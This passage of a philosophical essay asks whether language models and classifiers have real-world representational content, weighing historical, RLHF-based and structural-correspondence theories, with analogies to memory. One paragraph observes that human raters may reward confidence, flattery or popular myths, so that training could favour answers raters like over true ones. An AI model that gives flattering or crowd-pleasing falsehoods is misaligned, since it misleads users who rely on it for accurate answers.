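Suppose nobody had invented Othello, but a program had happened to produce the same lists of moves as meaningless strings. Training on them would produce the same weights and the same 64 readable states, but there would be no board for those states to represent. So the weights alone don't make the states about a board. A historical theorist can accept this, because the states reduced the error for different reasons in the two cases. The real lists have their pattern because they follow the rules of a game played on a board, while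 the board plays no part in explaining the pattern in the imaginary lists.

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for functions concerning the world mainly in later training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several of a model's answers to the same prompt, usually following guidelines that include truthfulness. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the language model the function of producing true statements, so that it fails when what it says about the world is false.

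The weak point is that people can only reward what they believe is true, and they may also reward confidence or flattery. If raters consistently preferred a popular myth to the truth, training would favour the myth. The function might therefore be to produce answers that raters like. Teleosemanticists face a similar choice with the frog, whose signal could represent insects or small dark things. They could perhaps argue that a preference for true answers explains enough of the model's success, but this depends on how good the raters were.

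Grindrod objects on different grounds. Models such as GPT-3 were already impressive before fine-tuning, so he finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure could determine whether they have content. This is not a strong objection to a historical theory, because such theories don't make content depend on performance. They imply that Swampman has no contents even though he behaves exactly like a person. The objection also assumes that fine-tuning is a small part of training, which may not remain true. Grindrod himself thinks that a model's *outputs* are meaningful because it uses words from a language that already has meanings, but this explanation does not extend to the model's internal states.

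Coelho Mollo and Millière think that CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, has no function concerning the world, even though its training data included photographs. Nothing in its training measured the results against the world itself. But the cat and dog classifier learned to match photographs with labels, which seems much the same. If CLIP's states don't represent cats, it is hard to see why the classifier's would.

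They also suggest that a prompt can give a model a temporary function. For example, a user might show it the numerical codes for a few colour names, then ask for the code for a new name. Whether the answer is right depends on the colour. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so a language model produced by pure chance could presumably acquire the same function from the same prompt, and would have no content until then.

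### What the labels stand for

Labelled training examples do not completely settle what a network represents, because the disjunction problem recurs in the training data. Cappelen and Dever imagine that a programmer wrongly labels three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. All the cases with that label are then either high risk or one of A, B and C. The network represents this disjunction if content depends on what the labelled cases actually share, but it represents high risk if content depends on what the programmer meant.

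The training objective could matter too. If SmartCredit puts a high-risk applicant's probability of being high risk at 0.001 rather than 0.01, a squared-error penalty rises only from 1.96 to 2.00. A logarithmic penalty rises from 2 to 3, so it discourages extreme mistakes much more strongly. Cappelen and Dever suppose that SmartCredit makes such mistakes about people who speculate in bitcoin. One way of linking content to the penalty would then imply that the network represents being high risk. Another would imply that it represents being either a bitcoin speculator or some other kind of high-risk applicant.

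They propose choosing whichever of these interpretations gives the network's users the most knowledge. Which one does so depends partly on how many bitcoin speculators there are and what the bank does with the ratings. Two networks with the same weights and the same training could then differ in content because different banks use them. If so, even a complete learning history would not be enough to show whether two networks share a representation.

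### Structure without history

A rival view bases content on structural correspondence. A map represents a city partly because the distances between points on the map match the distances between places. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) examines whether similar matches could give language models content about the world. In one study it discusses, Abdou and colleagues compared three language models' activations for colour words with a standard space of perceived colours and found a modest but statistically significant match. In another, Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in a model's activations that followed the order of historical events and the locations of places.

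Correspondence alone can't be enough for representation, because it is too easy to find. If four states have activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4, their order matches the order of four kings' reigns, the heights of four trees and the positions of four shops in a street. If correspondence were enough, the states would represent all of these and countless other things. Laakso and Cottrell's method avoids this problem by tracking which sample produced each activation, but it then relies on a causal connection as well as structure.

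Williams therefore adds the condition, which many philosophers accept, that the system must *use* the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. For example, rats have brain cells that are active in particular places. Cells for neighbouring places tend to have strong connections, and some models of navigation propose that the rat uses this network to find short routes. If so, the better the connections match the layout of a maze, the more often the rat will succeed.

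It is harder to show that a language model uses a match between its activations and the world. Its activations for colour words might match the relations among colours only because they match how people use the words, and word use might be all the model needs. The colour-naming networks that received only a sample's position in a database illustrate the problem. Their activations may have matched the colours, but only because the database listed the samples by colour and the networks succeeded by tracking the list. Williams concludes that text-only models representing the world remains a serious possibility, and that researchers need to find out which correspondences explain the models' success.

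This theory seems to treat all four networks alike, since they contain the same structure and use it in the same way, but its condition also includes success at a task, so the result depends on what determines the task. If past training determines it, the chance network has no task and no content. If present use determines it, the network gains content as soon as someone connects it to a camera and relies on its answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that structural theories also use causal and historical relations to settle content. This theory may therefore depend on history more than it first appears to.

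### Memories and their origins

A similar dispute concerns human memory. The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi claims that episodic memories are individuated by their causal history. Suppose you have an accurate mental image of your fifth birthday party. On his view, the image is a memory if it derives from your experience of the party, but not if it derives from a story your aunt told you later, even if the image and the brain state are exactly the same in both cases.

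The test in the commentary on Khalidi changes only the past and keeps everything inside the head the same. By that test, history is part of what makes the image a *memory*, but that may only reflect how we use the word. Psychologists might find that the same mechanism produces remembered and imagined scenes, and that knowing an image's origin never helps predict how it will fade or what will trigger it. They would then have good reason to put both images in one cognitive kind. History would explain why most such images are accurate without defining the kind.

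Whether the origin matters depends on the question. A court needs to know whether a witness saw the accident or heard about it afterwards, because the testimony is independent evidence only if the witness saw it. Someone studying how the brain constructs images of scenes may not need to know.

Suppose two laboratories happened to produce classifiers with identical weights, both of which label foxes as dogs. The first laboratory included foxes in its training photographs and deliberately labelled them "dog", because its customer wanted a detector for anything doglike. The second wanted its network to recognise domestic dogs and used no photographs of foxes. On most historical theories, the state that leads to the answer "dog" could represent doglike animals in the first network and domestic dogs in the second, so labelling a fox "dog" would be correct for the first network and a mistake for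 the second.

No comparison of activations would reveal this difference. CKA would be 1, every input would have the same nearest neighbours in both networks, and either network's late layer would work perfectly with the other's activations. The training records would reveal the difference, but they would not help anyone predict what either network will do with the next fox. Something other than history may also determine what counts as a mistake. A kennel that bought either network to count domestic dogs would call the answer wrong in both cases.
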